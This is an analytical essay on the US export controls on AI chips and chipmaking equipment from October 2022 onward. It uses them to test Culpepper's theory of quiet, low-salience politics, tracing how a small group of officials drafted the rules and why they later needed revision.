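# US semiconductor export controls since 2022 as a test of quiet AI governance

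## What is quiet governance, and how can the chip controls test it?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors that do the calculations for AI models, and of the machines that make these chips. Under these export controls, a seller needs the government's permission before sending the controlled goods, software or know-how abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. A small group of officials and outside experts designed the October 2022 rules with almost no public debate, and an open political fight over them came only in 2025 and 2026.

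That history bears on whether governments control the inputs to AI better in public or out of sight. Computing power, or compute, is one of the few such inputs that a government can count and stop at a border; ideas and software cross borders far more easily. Quiet governance means rule-making by officials and experts on an issue that ordinary voters barely notice, without mass campaigns or much debate in the legislature. The chip controls began as a fairly pure example and then stopped being one, so four years of results are now available for judging the method.

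### Licences, lists and foreign-made goods

Governments control exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can run a customer-service chatbot or a weapons simulation. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) explains that in the United States, Congress holds the constitutional power over foreign commerce and has delegated part of it to the president. The current statute for dual-use goods is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. Its predecessor expired, and presidents ran the system on emergency powers for nearly all of the period from 1994 to 2018. That suggests legislators lost little by leaving the subject alone.

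Until 1985 a single Commerce Department office both promoted American exports and licensed the sensitive ones. The Reagan administration moved licensing and enforcement out of that office to separate the two jobs, and BIS does that work today. An exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disagreements go through up to three levels of interagency committee and, if still unresolved, to the president.

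The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* that it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days each, close to the previous year's 60. In *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the law firm Miller & Chevalier describes heavy staff turnover, slower licensing and less engagement with the public. The two accounts cover slightly different periods, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely on BIS alone for evidence about itself.

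Under a licence requirement, an exporter needs BIS's permission to send an item to a given destination or customer. This is less strict than a ban, and its effect depends on how BIS treats applications. BIS normally refuses them under a "presumption of denial" but may well approve them under case-by-case review.

The licence requirement can apply to a customer as well as to a product. The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals to whom exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated 2025). The grounds for listing have since widened to include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from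 Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who goes on the list, and applications to export to those on it usually face a presumption of denial.

Even that presumption leaves room for approvals. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose current leadership is openly hostile to its predecessors. Most of them concerned Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. A control's practical force can therefore differ a good deal from its wording, depending on licensing decisions that few people outside the government and the firms ever see.

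Neither tool would reach far if it covered only goods exported from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign Produced Items* traces the original version to May 1959. Under the current text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item comes under US regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is such a product.

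Suppose a Chinese firm designs a chip and pays a Taiwanese factory to make it. Even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States, it is subject to US rules when the factory's essential machines embody the specified US technology. The sale may then need a licence. Almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses some American machines or software, so the rule lets the US government claim authority over chips that foreign companies make in other countries.

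### Why AI chips are a point of control

Export controls work badly on things that many countries make. Since 1969 Congress has directed the government to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether a buyer could get enough of a comparable item elsewhere. If the buyer can, the control fails to keep the item from them and American firms lose the sale.

AI chips came unusually close to passing that test in 2022. A handful of firms, nearly all American, design the chips that leading AI developers want, and Nvidia is far ahead of the rest. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. Its machines come from a few suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. A new competitor at any of these stages would need many years and a lot of money.

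The same facts mean that the United States controls only part of the chain. The issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security* describes the American approach as a mixture of dominance in chip design and coordination with allies, or pressure on them. Washington has long experience of coordinating with allies and pressing them. In 1949 it and its main European allies set up a coordinating committee, CoCom, to agree on what they would all withhold from the Soviet bloc. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*, CoCom worked largely out of public view, so quiet controls on technology predate AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in the 1990s, is looser, and its members cannot block one another's sales.

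### A procedure that is quiet by law

Most federal agencies must publish a draft regulation, invite comments and be ready to defend the result in court. In the 2018 act, Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary requirements for notice and comment and provisions for judicial review. The president must tell the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee about any proposed change in advance and explain its purpose, but nobody else has a right to advance notice.

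BIS often asks for public comments, but commonly only after issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication or soon after. By the time people comment, companies are already complying, and critics have to argue for changing a rule in force.

The controls are not secret, since BIS publishes its regulations, and exporters, foreign governments and specialist lawyers read them closely. The relevant idea is salience, which is how much attention the general public pays to an issue, as distinct from officials, firms and specialists, so a rule can occupy a whole industry for months and still have almost no salience.

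### What happens when voters are not watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives the most developed account of politics under low salience in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010). In the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper sums up the argument: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." The more the public cares about an issue, the less power organised business has to shape the rules in its favour.

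The evidence comes mainly from the law on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against the wishes of its managers. Culpepper points out in the opening chapter, *Corporate Control and Political Salience*, that people in a company have struck bargains over wages, health care and pensions, which a hostile buyer can break. Americans and Britons treat such takeovers as normal business. In continental Europe and Japan, political and business leaders long worked together to keep them rare, until the opening of capital markets strained that arrangement.

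France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan then ended up with different rules, and Culpepper wanted to know why. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often despite substantial political opposition. Neither the party in power nor the coalitions of interests that formed around the issue explained the differences.

From outside, this can look like failure, as a Dutch case shows. In 1997 the Peters Committee set out to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. According to *Quiet politics*, a review of Culpepper's book, a former chief executive chaired the committee, and its members came from the association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange, with nobody from the unions. Dutch companies mostly ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but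 Culpepper reads it as a success for the managers, because they achieved their main aim of keeping their defences against takeovers.

On this account, managers win such contests because they have a strong capacity to lobby and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise, which few others share. They can frame the problem for a journalist who has a day to learn it, and they sit on the working groups that draft the rules. Politicians could in principle learn enough to push back, but Culpepper explains in the chapter *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* that they seldom bother because neither voters nor the press care, so a fight with managers brings trouble and no votes. Parties of the left and the right both give way.

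Executive pay is the contrasting case, because people who have no opinion about takeover law do have one about bosses' salaries. A Swiss example postdates the book, so it tests the theory somewhat more fairly than the cases the theory was based on. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) summarises research on it by André Mach and colleagues. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the Swiss learned how much its managers had earned while the company was failing. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006 and collected the 100,000 signatures it needed. Business opposed the initiative, but 67.9 per cent of voters approved it in March 2013.

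According to an essay in American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The Chamber is among the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, but the issues that unite business behind it tend to be ones that voters also notice.

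A sceptic could object that this evidence is only correlational. Technical issues bore voters and also give firms their greatest advantage in knowledge, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains the pattern. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler 2026) isolates one causal step with a survey experiment on 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some participants, chosen at random, read an article about the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The others read a neutral article about a retailer.

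The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and by 0.10 in Britain. It also made people rate the issue as more personally important. People on the left and right reacted similarly. Among centrists and conservatives who read the article, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent. These attitudes were measured soon after people read a single article, and may not lead to votes or laws. But they suggest that an issue that is quiet because voters haven't thought about it can become loud quickly.

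### The theory after populism

Morgan and Ibsen's article introduced a set of studies of "noisy" politics, the populist and strongly partisan kind that spread after Culpepper's book appeared. They argue that no issue is quiet by nature. Technical subjects are less likely to become noisy, but a scandal or crisis can make them so, and so can people who lost out in a quiet deal and have every reason to protest publicly. Once Brexit became the dominant issue in British politics, nobody managed to return it to the experts, even though ministers and business groups insisted that the withdrawal treaty needed detailed technical work out of public view.

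Morgan and Ibsen also note that business sometimes wins when an issue has public attention. German banks helped loosen European rules on bank capital by persuading other firms and unions that the rules would choke off credit to small companies. Salience therefore weakens the advantage of business, but business can still win.

Replying to these studies in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) accepts much of the revision. Populists attack expertise and elites, both of which helped business take issues out of public debate and settle them privately. Business is also less united than it was, and single large companies now matter more than the associations that used to speak for them. Their strength often lies less in lobbying than in structural power: a government whose economy depends on a firm's investment has to consider the firm's interests even if the firm doesn't lobby.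 But Culpepper maintains that some issues, such as immigration and income tax, are characteristically loud. The same studies also suggest that quiet politics is still thriving. In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while maintaining its understandings with German carmakers.

This revised version fits the chip industry better than the original, because Nvidia does not need a trade association to get a hearing in Washington. The attack on expertise also matters for officials who make rules quietly, since they depend on deference to experts as much as managers do. Culpepper was writing about business and had less reason to pursue this point.

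### An awkward theory for quiet regulators

Culpepper's theory should worry anyone who hopes to govern AI quietly. It holds that regulated industries are strongest when an issue has low salience, because their knowledge then counts for most and their opponents have the least to gain from taking part. Expert committees do not prevent this. Culpepper observes that firms appoint or employ many of the experts, which tilts the result towards business before discussion begins.

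The 2022 chip controls were made under the conditions for quiet governance. The subject was highly technical, the industry understood it better than officials did, the rules threatened a large export market, and the public was not paying attention. BIS still closed much of the Chinese market to some of the most valuable firms in the United States, although these conditions would lead one to expect weak rules or rules written to suit the companies.

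The theory may not extend to national security. The Dutch and German legislators whom managers outmanoeuvred had no expertise of their own and no wish to acquire it, whereas the Departments of Defense and Energy employ people who understand advanced computing and whose careers do not depend on chip sales. But the industry may also have won later, since a company that loses when rules are announced can still gain concessions through the technical thresholds, the licences or the next administration. The first explanation is good news for quiet governance and the second is bad news. The text of the October 2022 rules is consistent with both, but events in the following years might show which is right.

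### The case for acting quietly

The opposing hope is that experts inside government can act early, act precisely, and do both without alerting rivals.

The strongest argument for quiet governance is speed, because public pressure usually comes after the damage. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 crash, in 2010. Republicans resisted until Senate hearings exposed what Goldman Sachs employees had written about the investments they were selling to clients, as Culpepper recounts in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* If the government waited for similar hearings before controlling AI chips, the chips would ship before the controls took effect.

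Quiet governance could also plausibly make rules more precise. Culpepper and colleagues argue that scandals move opinion because they reduce a complicated policy to a simple morality tale. A chip control needs a threshold in operations per second that covers the processors used to train large models but not the ones in games consoles. It is hard to imagine a mass campaign getting that number right. But a small group of officials could also get it wrong, with nobody outside to tell them before the rule takes effect. A quiet process excludes knowledgeable critics as well as lobbyists, and some people are both.

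The last hope for quiet governance is that it avoids an attention hazard, the risk that publicizing a technology's strategic importance leads rivals to pursue it harder. If a president declares on television that AI chips will decide the balance of power, foreign leaders may believe it and spend accordingly. A dry regulation might provoke less reaction. But Chinese officials can read the regulation on the day it appears, and Chinese companies feel the loss of supply soon afterwards, whether or not the American public is paying attention. Keeping that public uninterested protects against an attention hazard only if speeches, hearings and headlines would add to the alarm caused by the rule itself.

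### Five things to check

The export control policy that Congress wrote into the U.S. Code is a starting point for judging the record. It calls for controls to focus on core technologies that could pose a serious threat, with robust monitoring and enforcement. Congress also found that controls work best when several countries apply them together, and are less effective when one country acts alone and foreign supply is plentiful. The policy doesn't include durability, so that criterion has to come from political science.

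A single case cannot show what a more public version of the same policy would have achieved. For example, people would have tried to smuggle AI chips under any law. Each item below therefore also raises the question of whether more public attention would have changed the result.

1. Were the rules well designed? Good rules would have caught the chips that matter and left few easy ways round. Repeated repairs would count against the officials, unless the technology moved faster than anyone could have foreseen. Gaps that happened to suit the industry would count for Culpepper.

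2. Did they achieve their aim? The controls were supposed to hold back China's advanced computing, and with it the military uses of AI. The measure is how much compute China has compared with what it would have had otherwise, which is harder to estimate than how much it has.

3. Did buyers and sellers obey them? In the fiscal year 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks on end users in 73 countries, for exports of every kind, and all but 54 of them took place after the goods had shipped. Enforcement on that scale relies heavily on companies policing themselves.

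4. Did allies match them? Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean firms hold parts of the chain that American firms do not. In its latest report to Congress BIS concedes that allied controls on chipmaking equipment still fall short of its own.

5. Did they last? Publicity is no guarantee of permanence. Culpepper told Grossmann that rules born of scandal slowly get whittled away, and in 2018 Congress and the first Trump administration relieved a group of smaller banks of some of Dodd-Frank's requirements. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. Still, a politician who weakens a famous law runs some risk that voters will remember why it exists. Few voters could have said what the October 2022 rules were for.

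## How did a small group of officials come to write the October 2022 rules?

The officials behind the October 2022 rules worked out the main idea before they entered government, while at a university think tank and on the staff of a congressional commission. They argued that the United States should use its hold on the chip supply chain to limit China's progress in AI. Several of them took White House posts in early 2021. Turning the idea into a regulation took more than a year and a half, largely because other parts of the government disagreed about how far to go.

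Much of what outsiders know about that period comes from two accounts. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials for a September 2025 article in The Wire China. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Many of these officials were describing their own work, often anonymously, and Chivvis and Hsia warn readers about possible "self-aggrandizements". The Carnegie report also cites the Wire China article on several of the most important points, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

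### Controls that leaked

Earlier administrations had tried narrower controls, with poor results. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best server processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS writes in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the university went on to build world-leading supercomputers with the banned chips, because shell companies could still buy them.

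The first Trump administration had a similar experience with Huawei, which it put on the Entity List in 2019. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei, reasoning that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. Allen told The Wire China that officials found the episode "humbling". In 2020 the Commerce Department responded by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which let it stop TSMC from making the company's chips in Taiwan. It also put SMIC on the Entity List, and the administration pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

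These episodes showed that a control on named organisations fails if a front company can buy for them, and that applying US controls to foreign factories can seriously damage a Chinese firm. The October 2022 rules therefore covered all of China, whoever the customer was, and included chips made abroad. Allen reads the countrywide scope as an admission that Washington could no longer separate China's military buyers from its civilian ones.

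### A think tank and a commission

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started it with a $55 million grant. Open Philanthropy also paid for a lot of research on the dangers of advanced AI, so people might suspect that worries about such systems drove the chip rules.

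CSET's early papers on chips made an economic argument. In *AI Chips*, from April 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that developers using old or general-purpose chips would pay tens to thousands of times more for the same result, so a country without modern chips could still do AI research, but not affordably at scale. Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra were among the CSET scholars whose reports urged the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. CSET's researchers also thought China would struggle to replace that equipment because it lacked the expertise and the existing machines depended on American technology.

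The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did parallel work for Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Matheny was a member, and Chris McGuire, on loan from the State Department, directed its research. Its 2021 report, about 750 pages long, recommended export controls on China. The commission still aimed to stay two generations ahead in chips, a goal the White House later rejected as too modest. Allen told The Wire China that no institutions outside government did more than CSET and the commission to develop the policy.

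By 2021 Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and McGuire all worked in the Biden White House, at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, or at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Matheny's post spanned both. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and several former officials describe him as a key architect of the controls. McGuire joined the NSC's technology team and helped lead the search for chokepoints in the supply chain and for legal powers to use them.

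This helps explain the puzzle that Culpepper's theory raises. In Culpepper's cases, managers won partly because governments depended on firms for expertise. Here, a philanthropist and Congress had funded expertise outside the firms, and the people who had it now worked in the White House. They were not wholly independent of industry, since the NSC also consulted the leading AI developers informally when it assessed the risks. But those developers bought chips, competed with Chinese laboratories and had much less to lose from a ban than Nvidia did.

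### What the officials believed about compute

According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the NSC team assumed an "exponential correlation" between computing power and AI capabilities over time. The phrase is imprecise, because researchers had by then measured something closer to diminishing returns, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduced a language model's prediction errors by a roughly constant proportion. The amount of compute that developers used did grow exponentially.

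The policy argument still holds after the correction. If American developers quadruple their compute every year while Chinese developers, short of chips, only double theirs, the gap is a factor of two after one year and 32 after five. An early restriction would therefore set China back far more than the same restriction imposed a few years later, which is why the team thought speed mattered so much. The argument depends on the shortage lasting and on compute remaining what sets leading models apart.

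It is less clear whether these officials were also thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chivvis and Hsia write that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to AGI. In the endnote for that sentence, they name the official summary of a Biden–Xi meeting and link to a consultancy's explainer on AGI. Neither is evidence of what anyone in the White House believed in 2021.

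Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a simpler motive in a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He said the original aim was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input that it could turn into military and intelligence advantage. Large language models later changed officials' view of what the controls should cover. Sullivan said policy had to be based on the "distinct possibility" of transformative AI within a few years, but he declined to call it inevitable.

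Chhabra remembers it somewhat differently. In a September 2025 interview for ChinaTalk, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that the development of language models was already "a big focus" in 2022, but that other people found it easier to grasp that the same chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions and design weapons. Chhabra added that this use was real, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. By the time of the interview, Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company that argues for strict controls, and ChatGPT had long since made an early interest in language models look prescient. Even so, the concession about weapons is striking coming from an architect of the policy.

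The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the rules by citing nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It mentions China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the harms it describes are military ones and human rights violations.

For some of those involved, this was the whole case for the rules. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when the rules came out, had spent more than three decades at the Defense Department, much of it in logistics and weapons buying. At a Washington think tank event three weeks after the rules were published, he talked about sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons, and about AI that China was already using to repress its own people (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). The Pentagon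 worried that China's forces were catching up.

People could support the same rule for quite different reasons. An official who expected language models to transform warfare and one who wanted to keep good chips out of missiles did not have to settle which of them was right. A public campaign would probably have forced them to. Working quietly avoided that dispute, but it also meant that the published rationale left out much of what some of the officials who wrote the rule cared about.

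### The paper, the plan and the dispute

During the transition between administrations, the future officials already had instructions to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment, and controls on AI chips began as an extension of that plan. By the summer of 2021, the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, where cabinet members discuss national security, approved it. A first plan for the controls was ready by late 2021.

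That plan relied on the foreign direct product rule, and it influenced policy toward Russia before it took effect against China. Two people told The Wire China that, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States would not do to Russia what it was preparing to do to China. Washington used the rule against Russia straight after the invasion in February 2022. Sullivan later cited the results as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as deny it goods.

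Officials agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far they should go. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the NSC and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy were on one side. The US Trade Representative, the Commerce Department and, most vocally, the Treasury under Janet Yellen and her deputy secretary, Wally Adeyemo, were on the other.

Treasury officials did not trust China, but they expected it to catch up whatever the United States did. They thought it was better to keep Chinese systems dependent on American technology for as long as possible, which would give the United States leverage in later negotiations over AI. They believed that cutting off the best chips would encourage China to build its own industry, and that China might end up nearly as capable and no longer dependent.

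The NSC answered that Xi Jinping had already decided to replace American technology, so there was little dependence left to protect. It argued that selling chips in the meantime would only help China's military and its hackers develop AI sooner. Chhabra still challenges opponents to name an industry in which keeping China "addicted" to foreign technology has worked. Chhabra says China buys a product until it can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier and goes after the supplier's other markets.

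Both sides were forecasting, and neither could test its forecast on AI chips beforehand. To the credit of the process, secrecy did not shut out disagreement, and people senior enough to press the strongest objection to the policy raised it. But economists and chip specialists outside the government had no chance to examine either forecast. The record of the losing side is also thin, because Chivvis and Hsia's account of the Treasury's view comes mostly from a single former official.

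The Commerce Department doubted the policy, but its own bureau, BIS, had to write the rule. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned towards the Treasury's view. Yet she had personally recruited Estevez to run BIS, partly for his national security outlook, as he told the CNAS audience. Estevez also claimed that he did not balance trade against security at all, and that his superiors supported this approach.

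Biden sided with the NSC. Former officials recall that he told the team to be "surgical" with the chip controls but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China generally. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the resulting rules stretched existing law like a rubber band, as far as it would go.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on the timing. Berman and Chen report that Biden had signed off by early 2022, and they stress slow talks with the Netherlands and Japan, which Washington wanted to join in. Chivvis and Hsia attribute the delay until October to debate inside the government and to lobbying. Perhaps Biden approved the policy in principle and the departments kept fighting over the details, as often happens in Washington. In any case, the dispute led officials to start more cautiously and plan to update the controls about once a year, as chips improved.

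### What industry knew and what it did

Officials developed the controls in relative secrecy because they did not want China to see "the magnitude" of what they were doing, one former senior White House official told Chivvis and Hsia. A Chinese company that knew the controls were coming could have bought several years' supply in advance. Keeping the plans from China also meant keeping them from American companies with offices and customers there, so the industry had less information than the managers Culpepper describes usually do.

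Chip companies still lobbied against tougher controls. Former NSC officials told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the pushback was "withering", and one of them accused firms such as Nvidia of a "scorched-earth campaign" that exaggerated the damage to American industry. These officials were on the other side of the dispute, and it is unclear from their account how much of the lobbying came before October 2022. The Wire China reported that the new rules caught Nvidia off guard. The two accounts could both be right, since a company can campaign against tougher controls in general without having seen the rules being drafted, though it cannot then contest the specific thresholds in them.

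China was among the largest markets for American makers of chipmaking equipment. Once the rules were out, the three biggest, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a well-connected lobbyist and flooded Congress and federal agencies with letters complaining that the controls handicapped them against foreign rivals. This makes it hard to accept Chivvis and Hsia's claim that equipment makers were more supportive because they depended less on China.

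The equipment firms took a different approach from Nvidia's, and it seems to have worked better. One person who knew of the discussions told Berman and Chen that these firms cooperated just enough to persuade many officials that "smart, targeted" rules would be sufficient, and so kept a great deal of their Chinese business. A former senior Commerce official said that Nvidia wanted no line at all and might have done better by arguing about where the line should go. If these accounts are correct, they support Culpepper more than the announcement of the rules did, because the firms that gained something were those that offered technical help on details that hardly anyone else followed.

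### August to October 2022

By the summer of 2022 the officials had two pressing reasons to act. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip yet, and they wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could stock up. Then Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August. China fired missiles into the sea around the island, and in the week after Pelosi left it sent almost 200 aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone.

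One former official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to the exercises, which had only made them more urgent. The timing supports this, since the plan was by then more than half a year old. The crisis made the controls politically easier to impose, because relations with Beijing were already so bad that damaging them further was less of a reason to wait.

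On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without a public regulation. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also received a letter. But American law requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about important news, so Nvidia disclosed the restriction in a filing with the securities regulator, five weeks before the government had planned to make it public.

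The disclosure revealed part of the policy without the reasoning behind it. Nvidia's share price fell. Reporters thought the restriction applied only to the two companies and their current chips, and specialists spent September explaining that it would backfire because Chinese chip designers would win the customers Nvidia had lost. Allen, writing for CSIS, agreed that a ban on chips alone made little sense. The unpublished half of the policy, on equipment, was meant to stop China from making the replacements.

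Sullivan explained the wider aim on 16 September. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

The technical reason for the change was that a buyer can link many older chips to approach the computing power of fewer new ones, so a two-generation lead protects less than it seems to. Chhabra also gave ChinaTalk a historical reason. He said the Cold War committee CoCom had never aimed to keep the Soviets just two generations behind, and that this idea spread after 1991, when the United States had no rival preparing to fight it.

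Sullivan announced a large change of doctrine in public, to an audience that already understood the subject. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, hosted the speech. Its *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists Schmidt as chair and Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the staff of the AI commission, as chief executive. Liza Tobin, who led the think tank's work on economics, had been a China director on the NSC under both Trump and Biden.

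Chhabra did much the same two weeks later, at an online Brookings event on 30 September. Chhabra spoke of extending "absolute advantage" and singled out chipmaking equipment as very hard for China to copy (transcript in *Global China*, 2022), but did not mention that a rule on that equipment was a week away. A close listener could have guessed the target, but not the date or the scale.

BIS released the rules on Friday 7 October. In *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), trade lawyers at ArentFox Schiff warned clients to expect "total chaos for a while" and said they now understood why BIS's regulation writers had been so hard to reach for two weeks.

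### The legal route

The 2018 export control act gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more than one way to issue the October 2022 rules. Section 1758 of the act covers emerging and foundational technologies, a category that fits AI chips and the machines used to make them well, but it requires public notice and comment. BIS explained in the rule that it was not using section 1758 because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It relied instead on regional stability, an older ground for control, and on the act's general exemption from the usual rule-making procedure. As a further justification, it pointed out that the ordinary law on federal rule-making also exempts military and foreign affairs.

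The rule was exempt from other checks for the same reasons. Because it concerned foreign affairs, it did not count as a "significant regulatory action", the category for which the White House budget office reviews costs and benefits. BIS also did not have to analyse the effect on small firms. It estimated only the paperwork burden, about 1,700 more licence applications a year at roughly half an hour each, even though the rule closed much of the Chinese market to the leading American chip designers.

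The claim of urgency is open to some doubt, because the officials had a plan by late 2021, and if Biden approved it by early 2022, the government had time for a two-month comment period. The better argument for secrecy is that Chinese buyers would have learned from a published draft what to order and how long they had. Allen reports that Chinese firms already expected wider controls and were buying far more equipment than they needed. Advance notice would presumably have increased this stockpiling, but secrecy was already less effective than the officials had hoped.

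The rule took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. Goods already on their way to a port or aboard a carrier on 7 October could continue under the old terms if the seller exported them before 7 November, and a temporary licence let foreign firms keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test products for customers elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments by 12 December, including on whether the chip controls should be broader or different in scope. It later extended the deadline to 31 January 2023, nearly four months after the controls began.

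One provision shows the problems that a lack of consultation could cause. It required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if the machines involved were not American. Estevez acknowledged at the CNAS event that this had surprised a lot of people, and that BIS was preparing guidance because it had not meant the rule to cover "the billing clerk". When a reporter asked how many Americans had left their jobs in China because of it, he did not know. Companies would have raised these questions during a comment period.

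### Secret, quiet or neither?

Estevez told the same audience that an article by the host had called BIS the most important agency "no one's ever heard of". Reporters from the Financial Times, the Washington Post and the New York Times were there to ask questions. Both facts bear on whether "quiet" is the right word, which is easier to judge for insiders and the public separately.

The policy did not stay obscure to insiders for long. In July, Estevez told House and Senate committees that BIS was reviewing its China controls. Investors later reacted to the Nvidia letter, and two weeks after that a trade columnist dropped a planned piece on electric car tax credits to write CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* about Sullivan's speech. Republicans in Congress welcomed the resulting rules and asked for more. Chhabra said at Brookings that protecting American technology often got more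 press than the rest of the administration's technology strategy.

Estevez insisted that neither allies nor industry had been surprised, but he had reason to say so because he was asking both for cooperation. Analysts told The Wire China that the rules came as a sudden shock. Most likely, insiders expected tighter controls but underestimated how far they would go.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that the wider public paid little attention to the rules, though there is no count of headlines or congressional speeches to settle the question. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States four months later, in February 2023, people went outside to look for it, jokes and conspiracy theories filled social media, and Trump demanded that the military shoot it down, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The chip rules drew no comparable response, although they mattered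 far more to relations between the two countries.

It remained unclear even who had written the rules. In December 2022 Eric Slesinger, who had worked for several years in the US government, tried to guess how the team operated. In *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, he said he had no inside knowledge of who they were. He imagined a small, fast group, protected by senior leaders, that avoided the press and worked on an issue neither party had claimed. His guess about protection matches what officials later described. His guess about publicity is only partly right, since Chhabra had appeared at Brookings under his own name and title.

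The CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress was negotiating publicly in the same months, offers a rough comparison. The act, which subsidised chip factories in the United States, needed 60 votes in the Senate and took more than a year of bargaining. Negotiators dropped a proposal to make American investors report certain investments in China, and restrictions on such investment became final only in October 2024. The chip controls needed no votes and emerged in the form the White House wanted. The comparison is imperfect, because only Congress can spend $52 billion and the president already had the power to restrict exports. Still, the officials had chosen the one part of their programme that they could finish without persuading anyone outside the executive branch.

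## What do the rules forbid, and why did they need rewriting?

The October 2022 rule barred the export of the best AI chips to China and denied Chinese factories the means to make their own. Officials defined both sets of limits with numbers that an exporter could check against a data sheet. They revised many of these limits in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

### The chip threshold

In 2022 a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips.

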